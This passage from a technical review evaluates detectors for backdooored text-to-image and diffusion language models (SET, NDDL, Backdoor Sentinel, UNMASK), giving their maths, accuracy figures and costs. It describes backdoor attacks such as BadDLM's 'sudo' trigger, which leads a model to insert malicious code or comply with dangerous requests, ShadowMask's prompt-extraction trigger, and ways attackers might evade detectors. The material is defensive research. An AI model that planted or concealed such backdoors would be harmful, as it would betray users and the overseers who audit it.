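Weakening the attention changes the triggered output more than the benign one, because the trigger can lose much of its large share of the attention. Strengthening it changes the benign output more, since the trigger already has 98% of the attention and can gain almost nothing. Factors below and above 1 therefore provide different information. A real model may show the reverse pattern, and under IBA no single word has to dominate the attention.

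### What the theorem assumes

SET's theorem generalises the example. For a given step and layer, let D(λ) be the average squared difference over all benign prompts, or over all triggered ones. When λ is close to 1,

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

where Γ is the average sensitivity of that group of prompts. The theorem states that if Γ differs between the benign and the triggered group, their average differences also diverge for every λ close enough to 1, apart from 1 itself.

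Detection depends on whether a backdoor changes the sensitivity, and the theorem's condition assumes that it does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not derive this inequality from properties of the model. Their evidence for it comes from measurements on four backdoored models, where the benign and triggered curves separate.

Even if the assumption is true, two groups can have different averages while their individual members overlap heavily, and a detector has to judge individual prompts. The result also holds only near λ = 1, whereas SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20. In the two-word example, the benign output is more sensitive at λ = 1, but the triggered output moves further at λ = 0.2, where the formula underestimates the triggered prompt's squared difference by a factor of about 27. Li and colleagues say they do not expect the approximation to be accurate so far from 1, and they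 present the large factors as a practical way to strengthen the effect.

The theorem also does not predict which group will react more strongly. That depends on the attack, so SET cannot simply flag every prompt with a large reaction.

### Learning where benign prompts lie

SET instead learns what a normal reaction looks like from 1,000 benign prompts. It first rescales each number in the list using its mean and spread over those prompts. A small neural network, the encoder, then compresses the list into a short vector z. SET averages the benign vectors, discards the few farthest from the average, and averages the rest to get a fixed centre c.

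Training then pulls the benign vectors towards c and fits a sphere of radius r around it by minimising

r² + (1 / νN) · Σ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − r²)

where N is the number of benign prompts. The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalises benign prompts that fall outside it. The constant ν sets roughly what share of them may do so. SET's score for a new prompt is its squared distance from the centre, and SET flags the prompt if the score exceeds r².

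Li and colleagues describe the radius as adaptive, in contrast to a threshold set by hand. But the deployer still has to choose ν, which has much the same effect as choosing a false-positive rate. The paper does not report the value of ν.

### Accuracy by attack

Li and colleagues tested SET on five attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.4. NaviT2I and DAA-S were the strongest of the older methods on average.

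| Attack | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy | NaviT2I, AUROC | DAA-S, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 82.0% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% | 54.9% | 78.3% |
| Average | 95.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

SET and NaviT2I perform almost equally well against the first three attacks. About three-quarters of SET's average lead over NaviT2I comes from IBA, and the rest from EvilEdit. A deployer worried mainly about trigger words and characters would gain little by choosing SET over NaviT2I.

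The EvilEdit result calls for some caution. Li and colleagues made the triggered prompts by taking 500 captions that contained "cat" and changing the word to "beautiful cat". The benign prompts were 500 random captions, few of which would have mentioned cats. A detector that scores cat prompts as slightly unusual could therefore gain or lose AUROC without reacting to the backdoor. Using the same cat captions with and without "beautiful" would have been a cleaner test.

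On IBA, SET achieved an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of only 64.9%. Only accuracy depends on the threshold, so the gap suggests that SET's boundary, r², was in the wrong place. The sphere may have been too large, so that SET missed triggers, or too small, so that it flagged too many benign prompts. The paper reports neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate, but the accuracy limits both. If half the prompts were triggered, SET could have caught about 30% of the triggers without a false alarm, caught all of them while flagging about 70% of benign prompts, or fallen somewhere in between. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the best boundary would have achieved an accuracy of about 85%. SET's scores are therefore much more useful against IBA than its decisions, but a deployer receives only the decisions.

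SET has also not been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it. IBA trains its backdoor with a penalty based on the statistic that T2IShield uses, and a later attacker could add a similar penalty for unusual reactions to attention scaling. The SET paper mentions adaptive settings in its summary of results but reports no experiment with an adaptive attacker.

### The cost of six short runs

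Li and colleagues report no running time or number of denoiser passes, and their paper has no link to code. The method implies about 30 passes per check, because SET runs five steps under each of six settings, one normal and five scaled. That is 60% of the passes in a 50-step generation and about four times as many as NaviT2I needs for a typical MS-COCO caption. Unlike NaviT2I's, SET's number of passes does not rise with prompt length. The six runs are independent and could be batched, so on a GPU with spare capacity the user would wait little longer than the time for five steps (see "How the computational overhead is counted").

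Setting up SET takes another 30,000 passes for the 1,000 benign prompts, the same number as generating 600 images. The deployer has to repeat this for each new model, because the benign region depends on the model's weights.

### Why the number of steps matters so much

Li and colleagues varied only the number of early steps. The figure for five steps matches SET's average over the five attacks, so the figures for other step counts are presumably averages too.

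| Denoising steps | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 42.0% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| 7 | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| 9 | 30.8% | 49.5% |

In the paper, 7 and 9 could mean the first seven and nine steps or single later steps. The entry for one step means the same thing either way.

Li and colleagues suggest that measurements from the first steps are unstable and that the difference between triggered and benign prompts fades in later steps. Either explanation would fit an AUROC that falls towards 50%, but not one of 14.3%. An AUROC of 14.3% means that the triggered prompt lay closer to the benign centre than the benign prompt did in about six of every seven pairs. The measurements therefore did distinguish the two groups, but SET's score ranked them in reverse.

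One possible cause is that the model reacts more uniformly to triggered prompts than to benign ones. Benign prompts vary widely in content, so the model's reactions to them scatter around the centre. If a trigger produces nearly the same reaction every time, and that reaction happens to fall near the centre, triggered prompts will look exceptionally normal. BadActs, the text-classifier detector that Zhai and colleagues applied to image models, failed on BadT2I in a similar way. The SET paper does not test this explanation. It also does not give the results for each attack, so a middling average such as 42.0% could combine very good results on some attacks with very bad ones on others.

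NaviT2I gets its best results from the first step, where SET gets its worst. These findings are compatible because NaviT2I compares words within one prompt, whereas SET compares the whole prompt with other prompts. The first step can therefore be enough to identify the most important word but not to tell whether the prompt is unusual.

### Choosing settings without an attack to test on

SET is also sensitive to settings other than the number of steps. Li and colleagues tried 18 variants of SET, each with a single change from the default. None had an AUROC above 77.6%, and ten were below 50%.

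| Change from the default | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6% |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3% |
| All layers instead of the up and down blocks | 64.7% |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8% |
| 600 benign prompts | 37.8% |
| 800 benign prompts | 61.8% |
| 1,200 benign prompts | 44.5% |
| 1,500 benign prompts | 70.1% |

The results for the number of benign prompts are the hardest to explain. They peak at 1,000 prompts, fall to 44.5% at 1,200 and rise to 70.1% at 1,500. Li and colleagues argue that too few prompts describe the benign region poorly and that too many enlarge it, which fits the peak but not the fall and rise after it. Chance in training the encoder or choosing the prompts could cause such jumps, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how large that effect is.

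This sensitivity to settings is a problem under SET's threat model, in which the defender has only benign prompts. The defender can use those to check whether SET raises too many false alarms, but would need triggered prompts to check whether five steps detect a trigger better than three. Li and colleagues could compare the settings because they had planted the backdoors themselves. The paper describes no separate set of attacks for choosing the settings, so the average of 95.1% may be higher than a deployer would get on an unfamiliar model.

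Researchers in other fields have had the same difficulty with anomaly detectors, which learn from normal examples and flag whatever differs. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites one deep detector whose performance varied 37-fold with its settings. *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025) examined several methods for finding unknown particles, including Deep SVDD, which uses the same kind of sphere as SET. What the detectors found depended strongly on settings that physicists cannot tune without knowing the signal. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) describes choosing an anomaly detector without labelled examples as an open problem.

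The particle-physics study suggests combining several models to reduce dependence on any one setting. Combining SET variants could make detection worse, because more than half of those tested rank prompts the wrong way round on average. A more promising check would be to plant known backdoors in a copy of the model and see which settings detect them. This takes more work and skill than ordinary prompt screening, and the chosen settings might still fail on a different kind of attack.

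Li and colleagues, a different team, later compared NDDL with UFID, T2IShield, NaviT2I and one other defence, but did not include SET or IBA. Their paper therefore does not provide an independent test of SET, which would help establish how far its results carry over.

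## NDDL: checking the middle of the generation

Like SET, NDDL learns from benign prompts how a model normally behaves and flags prompts that make it behave differently. SET does this by disturbing the model's attention and measuring the reaction, whereas NDDL checks whether each denoising step follows from the previous one in the usual way, without altering the generation. Li and colleagues, who presented NDDL in September 2026, got their best results from the middle of the generation and their worst from the beginning, which raises doubts about NaviT2I's approach of examining only the first step.

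### What NDDL measures at each step

NDDL takes twelve measurements from three sources.

| Source | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | How evenly attention spreads over the tokens; how complex the attention maps are; each token's share of attention; how much the attention heads differ |
| Partly denoised array | Size of the values; amount of coarse, medium and fine detail; change since the last step; change in the rate of change |
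| Predicted noise | Size of the values; their spread; amount of coarse, medium and fine detail; change since the last step |

Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within one layer. NDDL reads only the denoiser's first cross-attention layer. It measures the array and the noise separately for each channel (one of the grids that make up the array).

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the twelve measurements produce 142 numbers per step, while the array alone contains 16,384. NDDL rescales each number by its median and typical spread over benign prompts. It also scales each of the three groups according to its size, so that the 94 attention numbers do not outweigh the 24 from each of the other two sources.

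### Predicting the next step

A small neural network learns how this summary normally changes. It receives the summary r(t) and the step number t, and predicts the change to the next step, G(r(t), t). The predicted summary is therefore

r̂(t + 1) = r(t) + G(r(t), t)

The network trains only on benign prompts. At run time, NDDL compares its prediction with the summary that the model actually produces. With d numbers in the summary, the error at step t is

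E(t) = (1/d) · ‖r(t + 1) − r̂(t + 1)‖²

Suppose the summary has only two numbers, currently 3.0 and 1.0, and the network predicts 2.5 and 1.2 for the next step (all figures here are invented). A benign prompt produces 2.4 and 1.2, so the error is (0.1² + 0²) / 2 = 0.005. A triggered prompt produces 2.1 and 1.6, so the error is (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16.

NDDL then divides part of the generation into short windows, such as five steps each, and averages the error within each window. The prompt's score is the highest of these averages.

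| Steps | Average error, benign prompt | Average error, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 21–25 | 0.009 | 0.120 |
| 26–30 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Score (highest) | 0.009 | 0.120 |

Averaging all 15 steps would have lowered the triggered prompt's score from 0.120 to 0.050. In the researchers' tests, long windows diluted the signal this way, and single steps were also less reliable than short windows.

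The threshold is μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of a separate set of benign prompts. If μ is 0.010, σ is 0.004 and m is 3, the threshold is 0.022, and NDDL flags only the triggered prompt. Li and colleagues do not give the value of m that they used.

### Accuracy, and the attack called STEBA

Li and colleagues tested NDDL on five attacks, including MasqLoRA and STEBA, which this report has not yet described. MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that modifies a model. STEBA comes from *STEDiff*, in which Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only a few denoising steps matter much for planting a backdoor. STEBA exploits this and a similar redundancy in the model's weights to plant a backdoor up to 15 times faster than ordinary fine-tuning and with 82% less GPU memory. The same paper introduces a detector, STEDF.

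| AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NDDL | STEDF | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| EvilEdit | 98.6% | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.3% | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| Rickrolling | 98.1% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| STEBA | 97.0% | 89.6% | 80.4% |

NDDL's lead is largest on STEBA. This may be because STEBA leaves the first denoising step almost undisturbed, which would give NaviT2I little to measure, but the NDDL paper does not test this. The gap was wider still on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, where NDDL scored 97.0% on STEBA, compared with 83.1% for STEDF and 71.6% for NaviT2I.

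The comparison with STEDF needs care because Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to tell malicious models from benign ones and do not explain how they made it judge individual prompts.

Li and colleagues' AUROC figures are also unusually close to their accuracy figures. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests, the two never differ by more than 1.1 points for any method, whereas NaviT2I's developers found an average gap of 7 points. An AUROC calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores equals the accuracy when half the test prompts are malicious. Li and colleagues may have calculated theirs this way, in which case it can't be compared with the AUROCs in other papers.

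NDDL also works on diffusion transformers, though less well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a Rickrolling backdoor, its AUROC was 92.7%, compared with 82.5% for NaviT2I and 40.1% for UFID. On PixArt-alpha, another diffusion transformer, the figures were 91.7%, 87.0% and 50.6%. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 backdoor was again in the text encoder, not in the transformer.

The three sources of measurements are much more useful in combination. On BadT2I, attention alone gave an AUROC of 62.3%, the array 59.5% and the predicted noise 62.9%, while all three together gave 99.2%. If the three were independent and their scores followed bell curves, combining them would give only about 70%. The rest of the gain must come from how they depend on one another. For example, the network may predict the next array much better when it also has the attention as input, which would make an abnormal step easier to detect.

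### Early, middle and late steps

Li and colleagues split the 50 generation steps into three stages and ran NDDL on each, with five-step windows, to find the most useful stage. They used one attack, BadT2I, on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Stage | Steps | Rank | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1–15 | Worst | The trigger has not yet had enough effect |
| Middle | 16–30 | Best | The deviations are easiest to distinguish |
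| Late | 31–50 | Second | Benign generations vary more, which hides some of the deviation |

Zhai and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion for NaviT2I, which became less accurate at later steps.

The NDDL paper reports that NaviT2I detected the same BadT2I attack with an AUROC of 96.9% using only the first step. This is evidence that the early steps contain information about the trigger. The poor result for steps 1 to 15 therefore reflects what NDDL measures in those steps.

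### Can both findings be right?

NaviT2I compares two versions of a prompt on the same noisy array, as does Theorem 4.1, the NaviT2I paper's argument for checking the first step. NDDL instead follows a single generation, in which each step builds on the previous ones. A trigger could push the generation off course in the first steps, but the effect might not become obvious until later.

Li and colleagues give a bound that describes how such a deviation can spread. Let e(t) be the difference between the summaries of a triggered and a benign generation, and δ(t) the additional push from the backdoor at step t. They assume that a normal step multiplies an existing difference by at most L(t). Then

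‖e(t + 1)‖ ≤ L(t) · ‖e(t)‖ + ‖δ(t)‖

Suppose the two generations start with the same summary and the backdoor adds a push of 0.1 at every step. If L is 1, the deviation can reach 0.5 after five steps and 3.0 after 30. If L is 0.5, each step halves the existing deviation before the next push, so the deviation never exceeds 0.2.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows a deviation to build up but does not show that one does, and the researchers do not measure L. The bound also does not predict that the middle is the best place to check, because with L equal to 1 and a steady push, it keeps rising until step 50.

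NDDL's score does not measure e(t) directly, because the network makes a new prediction from the observed summary at every step. A second result in the paper bounds this prediction error. If the network's own error is at most η(t), a benign generation has a prediction error of at most η(t), and a triggered one has an error of at least ‖δ(t)‖ − η(t). The triggered error is certain to be larger only if the push at that step is more than twice η(t). This condition does not include the deviation from earlier steps.

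Accumulated deviation could still raise the score by leading the generation into states that weren't in the network's training data, where its predictions would probably be poor. But the second result doesn't support this explanation, because it assumes that the network stays accurate for triggered generations too.

Another explanation, which also applied to SET, is that NDDL compares each prompt with other prompts, whereas NaviT2I compares words within one prompt. Both explanations remain conjectures until someone measures both kinds of difference at each step on the same backdoored models.

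The best stage to check may also depend on the attack, with one stage working best for BadT2I and another for EvilEdit. Li and colleagues ran 500 prompts with and without each trigger and compared the attention, arrays and predicted noise at every step. All five attacks caused clear differences, but the timing varied by attack.

### Backdoor Sentinel: a simpler test of the predicted noise

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an earlier detector that also follows one generation but finds the traces of BadT2I near the beginning. The detector measures how much the predicted noise changes between neighbouring steps. This change is usually small and regular for a benign prompt, but a trigger causes sudden jumps at certain steps.

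In the paper's setting, a company runs the model and an outside auditor checks it. The auditor cannot see the weights, attention or activations. The company supplies a log of the predicted noise at every step, along with logs for 500 benign prompts. This is less access than NDDL or NaviT2I requires, but more than UFID requires.

The detector calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change at each step over the benign prompts. It flags a prompt if the change at any of the first 30 steps exceeds

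μ + kσ

The multiplier k ranges from 2.5 at the steps where benign prompts vary most to 6 at those where they vary least. Using a low multiplier at every step would cause many false alarms. For example, a multiplier of 2.5 at all 30 steps would wrongly flag about 17% of benign prompts if the changes were independent and followed a bell curve.

| AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Backdoor Sentinel | NaviT2I |
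|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 100% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| Personalisation backdoor | 81.3% | 65.8% |
| EvilEdit | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Average | 90.8% | 84.6% |

Average accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. The EvilEdit result needs the same caution as SET's, because all the triggered prompts mentioned dogs and none of the benign ones did. No published test compares Backdoor Sentinel with NDDL on the same prompts.

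Wang and colleagues found that most of the jumps occur early. For BadT2I, they placed the abnormal region in the first 20% of the generation, or ten of 50 steps. But NDDL did worst on BadT2I in the first 15 steps. Both methods follow a single generation rather than comparing two prompts, so that distinction cannot explain the conflict.

The thresholds may explain it. NDDL's summary includes the change in predicted noise, but NDDL averages it with more than a hundred other numbers and over several steps, and applies the same threshold to every window. Backdoor Sentinel examines the change on its own and has a separate threshold for each step, so it could catch a brief jump that NDDL misses.

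For EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor, the abnormal region covered the first 60% of the generation. The personalisation backdoor disturbed the noise only slightly at first and more strongly in the middle or later. Wang and colleagues attribute NaviT2I's AUROC of 65.8% on this attack to that pattern. NaviT2I's developers had reported 99.8% on a version of the attack that used the trigger "* car" instead of "<dog-toy>", so NaviT2I's accuracy clearly depends on the details of the attack.

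Zhai and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training BadT2I only on the noise levels from the last 40% of the generation, which the detector does not check. The backdoor never activated. Training on the first 60% instead produced a backdoor that always worked, but the detector classified more than 93% of prompts correctly. This supports their view that the prompt has to act early, even if some of its effects become visible later.

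Backdoor Sentinel needs adjusting for different models and settings. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion transformer, does not predict noise directly, so the researchers measured the change in the array instead and lowered the multipliers to between 1.5 and 2. With these changes, Backdoor Sentinel's AUROC was 83.0% for BadT2I's invisible character and 92.1% for its sentence trigger. NaviT2I scored 50.5% on both, no better than guessing. Because BadT2I retrains the denoiser, this is evidence that NaviT2I can miss a backdoor in a transformer's own weights. But an auditor without triggered prompts would have no obvious way to choose Backdoor Sentinel's new multipliers.

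Detection also became much worse when the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, differed from the one used to produce the benign logs. Users can change this setting, so the company would need a separate set of logs for each value it allows.

### What a verdict at step 30 means for a service

Li and colleagues report no running time for NDDL. If it examines steps 16 to 30, as their stage test suggests it should, the model has to complete 30 of its 50 denoising steps before NDDL can clear a prompt. Because the score is the highest window average, a service could stop a malicious prompt as soon as one window's average exceeds the threshold, but the first window ends at about step 20. The service would therefore do 40% to 60% of the denoising work for each malicious prompt it stops.

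Zhai and colleagues' timings on an RTX 3090 imply 0.15 seconds per pass, so generation reaches step 30 after about 4.5 seconds. NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt on the same card. If the prompt is benign, the service continues from step 30 to the finished image, so NDDL's 30 passes are not wasted (see "How the computational overhead is counted"). NDDL's measurements also take time. One of them requires a matrix decomposition for every attention head at every step, and nobody has published how long that takes.

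Backdoor Sentinel can stop a malicious prompt sooner. Wang and colleagues report that it takes 8.3 steps on average, compared with seven passes for NaviT2I, and adds no noticeable time on a server with two A100 chips. The average presumably covers only flagged prompts, since a benign prompt exceeds no threshold and the detector has to check all 30 steps before clearing it.

### Finding the trigger takes many more runs

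Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it can look for the words responsible. It replaces each word in turn with common words that carry little meaning and rescores the prompt each time. Li and colleagues give nine examples: "a", "an", "the", "this", "that", "some", "and", "with" and "of". NDDL first discards any substitute that changes the scores of benign prompts too much. If the median score over the remaining substitutes is far enough below the original, the replaced word is probably part of the trigger.

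Using several substitutes protects against an unlucky choice. The word "this", for example, is already part of BadT2I's trigger "I like this photo.", so replacing "this" with "this" has no effect. One such failure hardly affects the median.

The protection requires a lot of computation. For a prompt of ten words and nine substitutes, NDDL needs 10 × 9 = 90 new runs. At 30 steps each, they take 2,700 denoiser passes, as many as generating 54 complete images. They would take nearly seven minutes on an RTX 3090 if run one after another. T2IShield's search takes about 39 seconds, and NaviT2I has already identified its most suspicious word by the time it flags the prompt.

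| Share of prompts with every trigger token found | NDDL | NaviT2I | T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 98.8% | 96.8% | 86.8% |
| Several tokens | 98.5% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| Special character | 96.0% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Sentence | 89.2% | 81.5% | 73.8% |

For a short trigger, the extra runs improve on NaviT2I by only about two points. They are easier to justify for a sentence trigger, or when a deployer wants to use the trigger to repair the model and can run the search overnight.

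Backdoor Sentinel repairs the model without finding the trigger. It makes 100 variants of one flagged prompt by adding different descriptions around it, then retrains the model to draw them as a clean model would. The retraining uses only the noise levels in the abnormal part of the generation. This took about three minutes on one A100 and reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. The repair requires a clean model that can draw the same things, and a deployer who has one may prefer to use it instead.

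## UNMASK: one-step screening in diffusion language models

UNMASK, published in November 2026, screens prompts for masked diffusion language models, which generate text instead of images. Like NaviT2I, it masks each token of the prompt in turn and runs only the first denoising step. Masking suits these models particularly well because they are trained to fill in blanks, so a prompt with a masked token resembles their training data.

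### How a masked diffusion model writes

Most language models write from left to right, choosing each token based on all the text before it. A masked diffusion model instead fills in an answer of fixed length, such as 128 positions, where a mask token marks each blank. Each denoising step has two parts.

1. The denoiser reads the prompt and the partial answer. For every blank, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
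2. The decoder, the program that controls the generation, fills in some of the blanks, often those with the most confident predictions, and leaves the others for later steps.

A four-word answer to a question about the capital of France might develop like this:

| Steps completed | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ Paris |
| 2 | ▢ capital ▢ Paris |
| 4 | The capital is Paris |

A left-to-right model would have had to write "The capital is" before it reached "Paris".

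A diffusion language model gives a detector two kinds of information that a left-to-right model does not directly provide. It can predict the whole answer in one pass of the denoiser, before generating any of it. It can also estimate how likely a word is at any point in the prompt, using the words on both sides.

### BadDLM and ShadowMask

UNMASK's developers tested it on two attacks from May 2026. *BadDLM* (Zhai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) plants backdoors that make a model mention a chosen brand, express hostile opinions, comply with dangerous requests or insert malicious code. The main trigger is the word "sudo". In one example, a clean model suggests Brooks and Asics when asked for comfortable marathon shoes, while the backdoored model recommends Nike when "sudo" precedes the same request. Adding "sudo" to a request about dinner has no visible effect.

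A masked diffusion model learns only from the tokens that are masked during training. Random masking often leaves the attacker's words visible, and the model then learns nothing about them. BadDLM therefore masks those words more often, raising a 50% masking rate to 86% at the default setting. On LLaDA-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the backdoors worked on 91% to 95% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% to 52% for ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data.

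*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMask, an attack that changes the blanks themselves. In poisoned training examples, the trigger can replace the mask token, so the model learns to turn the trigger into the attacker's text. One trigger, "scooted", makes the model output a demand for its own system prompt, the hidden instructions a service gives its model. The attack succeeded almost every time.

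Cao and colleagues also tried some cheap ways to disable the backdoor:

- **Fewer denoising steps.** The attack's success rate stayed at 100% from 1,024 steps down to 32.
- **Deleting random tokens from the prompt.** Deleting less than 10% left the success rate above 90% in most cases. Deleting more damaged the answers, and even a clean model then gave acceptable ones to fewer than 70% of questions.
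- **Paraphrasing the prompt**, as PEPPER does for images. With an emoji as the trigger, the success rate fell only from 100% to 94.9%, while the share of acceptable answers fell from 82.8% to 66.4%.

### How UNMASK scores a prompt

For a prompt of m tokens, the check has five steps.

1. Prepare m + 2 inputs: the original prompt, m copies with one token masked in each, and one copy with every token masked. Leave the whole answer blank in all of them.
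2. Run the denoiser once on all the inputs in a single batch.
3. Calculate each token's influence, which is how much masking it changes the predicted answer.
4. Calculate each token's independence, which is how poorly the rest of the prompt explains it.
5. Multiply the two. The highest product is the prompt's score, and the token that produced it is the suspected trigger. Flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold calculated from benign prompts.

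Influence uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let p(w) be the probability of token w at answer position j given the original prompt, and q(w) its probability when prompt token i is masked. The divergence at that position is

Dⱼ = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 if masking the token changes nothing. The influence of token i is the average of the five largest values of Dⱼ among the 128 answer positions. An average over all 128 would dilute the effect of a trigger that changes only a few words, such as the name of a shoe brand.

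Independence compares two probabilities for token i at its own place in the prompt. The model assigns the probability c when it can read the rest of the prompt, and b when the entire prompt is masked. Then

independence = b / (b + c)

The formula applies Bayes' rule to two explanations of the token. Its probability is c if it belongs in the sentence and b if someone inserted it regardless of the sentence. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the chance that someone inserted the token is b / (b + c).

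Even odds overstate the chance that a token was inserted, since very few tokens in real prompts are triggers. But when Wang and colleagues tried odds from 10 to 1 in favour of insertion to 16 to 1 against it, the average detection rate was highest at even odds or odds slightly in favour of insertion.

### A worked token

Suppose a backdoor inserts malicious code whenever a prompt contains "sudo", and a user enters "sudo write a Python function to add two numbers lol". The numbers below are invented.

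| Token | c (prompt visible) | b (prompt masked) | Independence | Influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 0.000002 | 0.000018 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 4.50 |
| Python | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| lol | 0.00003 | 0.00007 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

For "sudo", the five largest divergences might be 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which average 5.0. Its independence is 0.000018 / 0.00002 = 0.90, so its score is 0.90 × 5.0 = 4.50.

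"Python" also has a large influence, because the answer would look different in another programming language. But the word fits a request for a function, so its independence is close to zero. "lol" is out of place but hardly affects the code. Only "sudo" is both out of place and influential, and any threshold between 0.014 and 4.50 would flag the prompt because of it.

Unlike NaviT2I's score, which is a ratio between words in the same prompt, UNMASK's score is an absolute amount that depends heavily on the backdoor. Thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348 across the 40 backdoored models tested, so a deployer cannot copy a threshold from one model to another.

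UNMASK calculates b and c from the model under test, so the deployer does not need a clean model. On ShadowMask, taking the two probabilities from the clean original model instead lowered the average detection rate from 99% to 46%. The backdoor must therefore change how the model predicts the trigger word, as well as how it answers.

### Influence before the first word appears

As with NaviT2I, a mathematical result supports checking at the first step. Let P be the probabilities of all possible complete answers to the original prompt, and Q the probabilities when one prompt token is masked. Now reveal part of the answer, Z. The total difference between P and Q splits into two parts:

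D(P ‖ Q) = D(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + Δ

The first part is the difference already visible in the revealed words. The second, Δ, is the average difference that remains between the predictions for the whole answer under the two prompts once those words are known. The total is fixed, and revealing more words can only increase the first part, so Δ can only shrink, from the total before any word appears to zero when the answer is complete. On average, a prompt token therefore has the most remaining influence at the start.

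The proof assumes that the rule for revealing words does not depend on which of the two prompts is used. A decoder that first fills in the blanks with the highest-confidence predictions violates this assumption, because the prompt affects which blanks those are.

A more serious gap is that the result applies to complete answers, but UNMASK measures one answer position at a time. Wang and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. In a concrete version of it, the answer has two positions, each either "yes" or "no".

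| Answer | Probability, original prompt | Probability, token masked |
|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 45% | 5% |
| no no | 45% | 5% |
| yes no | 5% | 45% |
| no yes | 5% | 45% |

The masked token matters because it decides whether the two words usually agree. Yet at each position taken alone, "yes" has a probability of 50% in both columns, so the measured influence at the first step is zero. Once the first word is known, the probabilities for the second are 90% and 10% in one case and 10% and 90% in the other. The divergence rises to 1.76, so a measurement at the second step would have detected the token's influence.

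A backdoor that always inserts the same command is very hard to hide this way, because it makes particular words much more likely at particular positions. A backdoor that changes only how words combine might be easier to hide, but none of the backdoors tested was designed to do this.

Early measurement worked for the backdoors tested. The developers tracked the trigger's influence through all 128 steps in three backdoored models, using 100 triggered prompts for each. The influence peaked within the first eight steps for 99, 86 and 98 of the prompts respectively, and after 16 steps it had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its initial value. This agrees with the results for NaviT2I, which also compares versions of one prompt, but not with those for SET and NDDL.

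### Detection rates

Wang and colleagues tested 40 models, eight backdoored with BadDLM and 32 with ShadowMask. For each model, they used 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it, so the detector could not rely on differences in subject matter. At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNMASK detected an average of 99.3% of the triggered prompts. This average is taken over twelve groups, with each BadDLM model as its own group and the ShadowMask models in four groups of eight. Weighting all 40 models equally gives almost the same result.

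No earlier defence existed for these models, so the developers adapted seven defences from other kinds of model. The best of the seven, masked likelihood, had a detection rate of 54.8%. It averages how improbable each token of the prompt is given the others. The next table shows detection rates on LLaDA-8B, including those for UNMASK with only one of its two factors.

| Backdoor | UNMASK | Influence alone | Independence alone | Masked likelihood |
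|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, malicious code | 100% | 96% | 100% | 80% |
| BadDLM, dangerous requests | 100% | 2% | 100% | 64% |
| BadDLM, hostile opinions | 100% | 67% | 84% | 59% |
| BadDLM, brand name | 100% | 5% | 100% | 47% |
| ShadowMask, average of eight | 99% | 46% | 66% | 51% |

Influence alone is unreliable because ordinary words can matter as much as the trigger. Independence alone is enough for three of the four BadDLM backdoors, but this result reflects the choice of test triggers as well as the method. "sudo" is conspicuously out of place at the start of a request for shoes, and so are most of the ShadowMask triggers, which include "gallivanted", "kerfuffle" and "widdershins". Detecting ShadowMask still requires both factors, which together catch far more than either alone.

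STRIP, which checks whether the output stays the same when the input is altered, detected no more than 7% of triggered prompts in any group. The adapted version replaces half the tokens in each copy of the prompt, so a one-token trigger disappears from about half the copies, which may explain much of the failure.

The threshold also works better in practice than the image detectors' thresholds. When the developers calculated it from 50 benign prompts, UNMASK classified 94% to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly. A detector that catches every trigger and wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts would score 97.5%, so there was little room for improvement.

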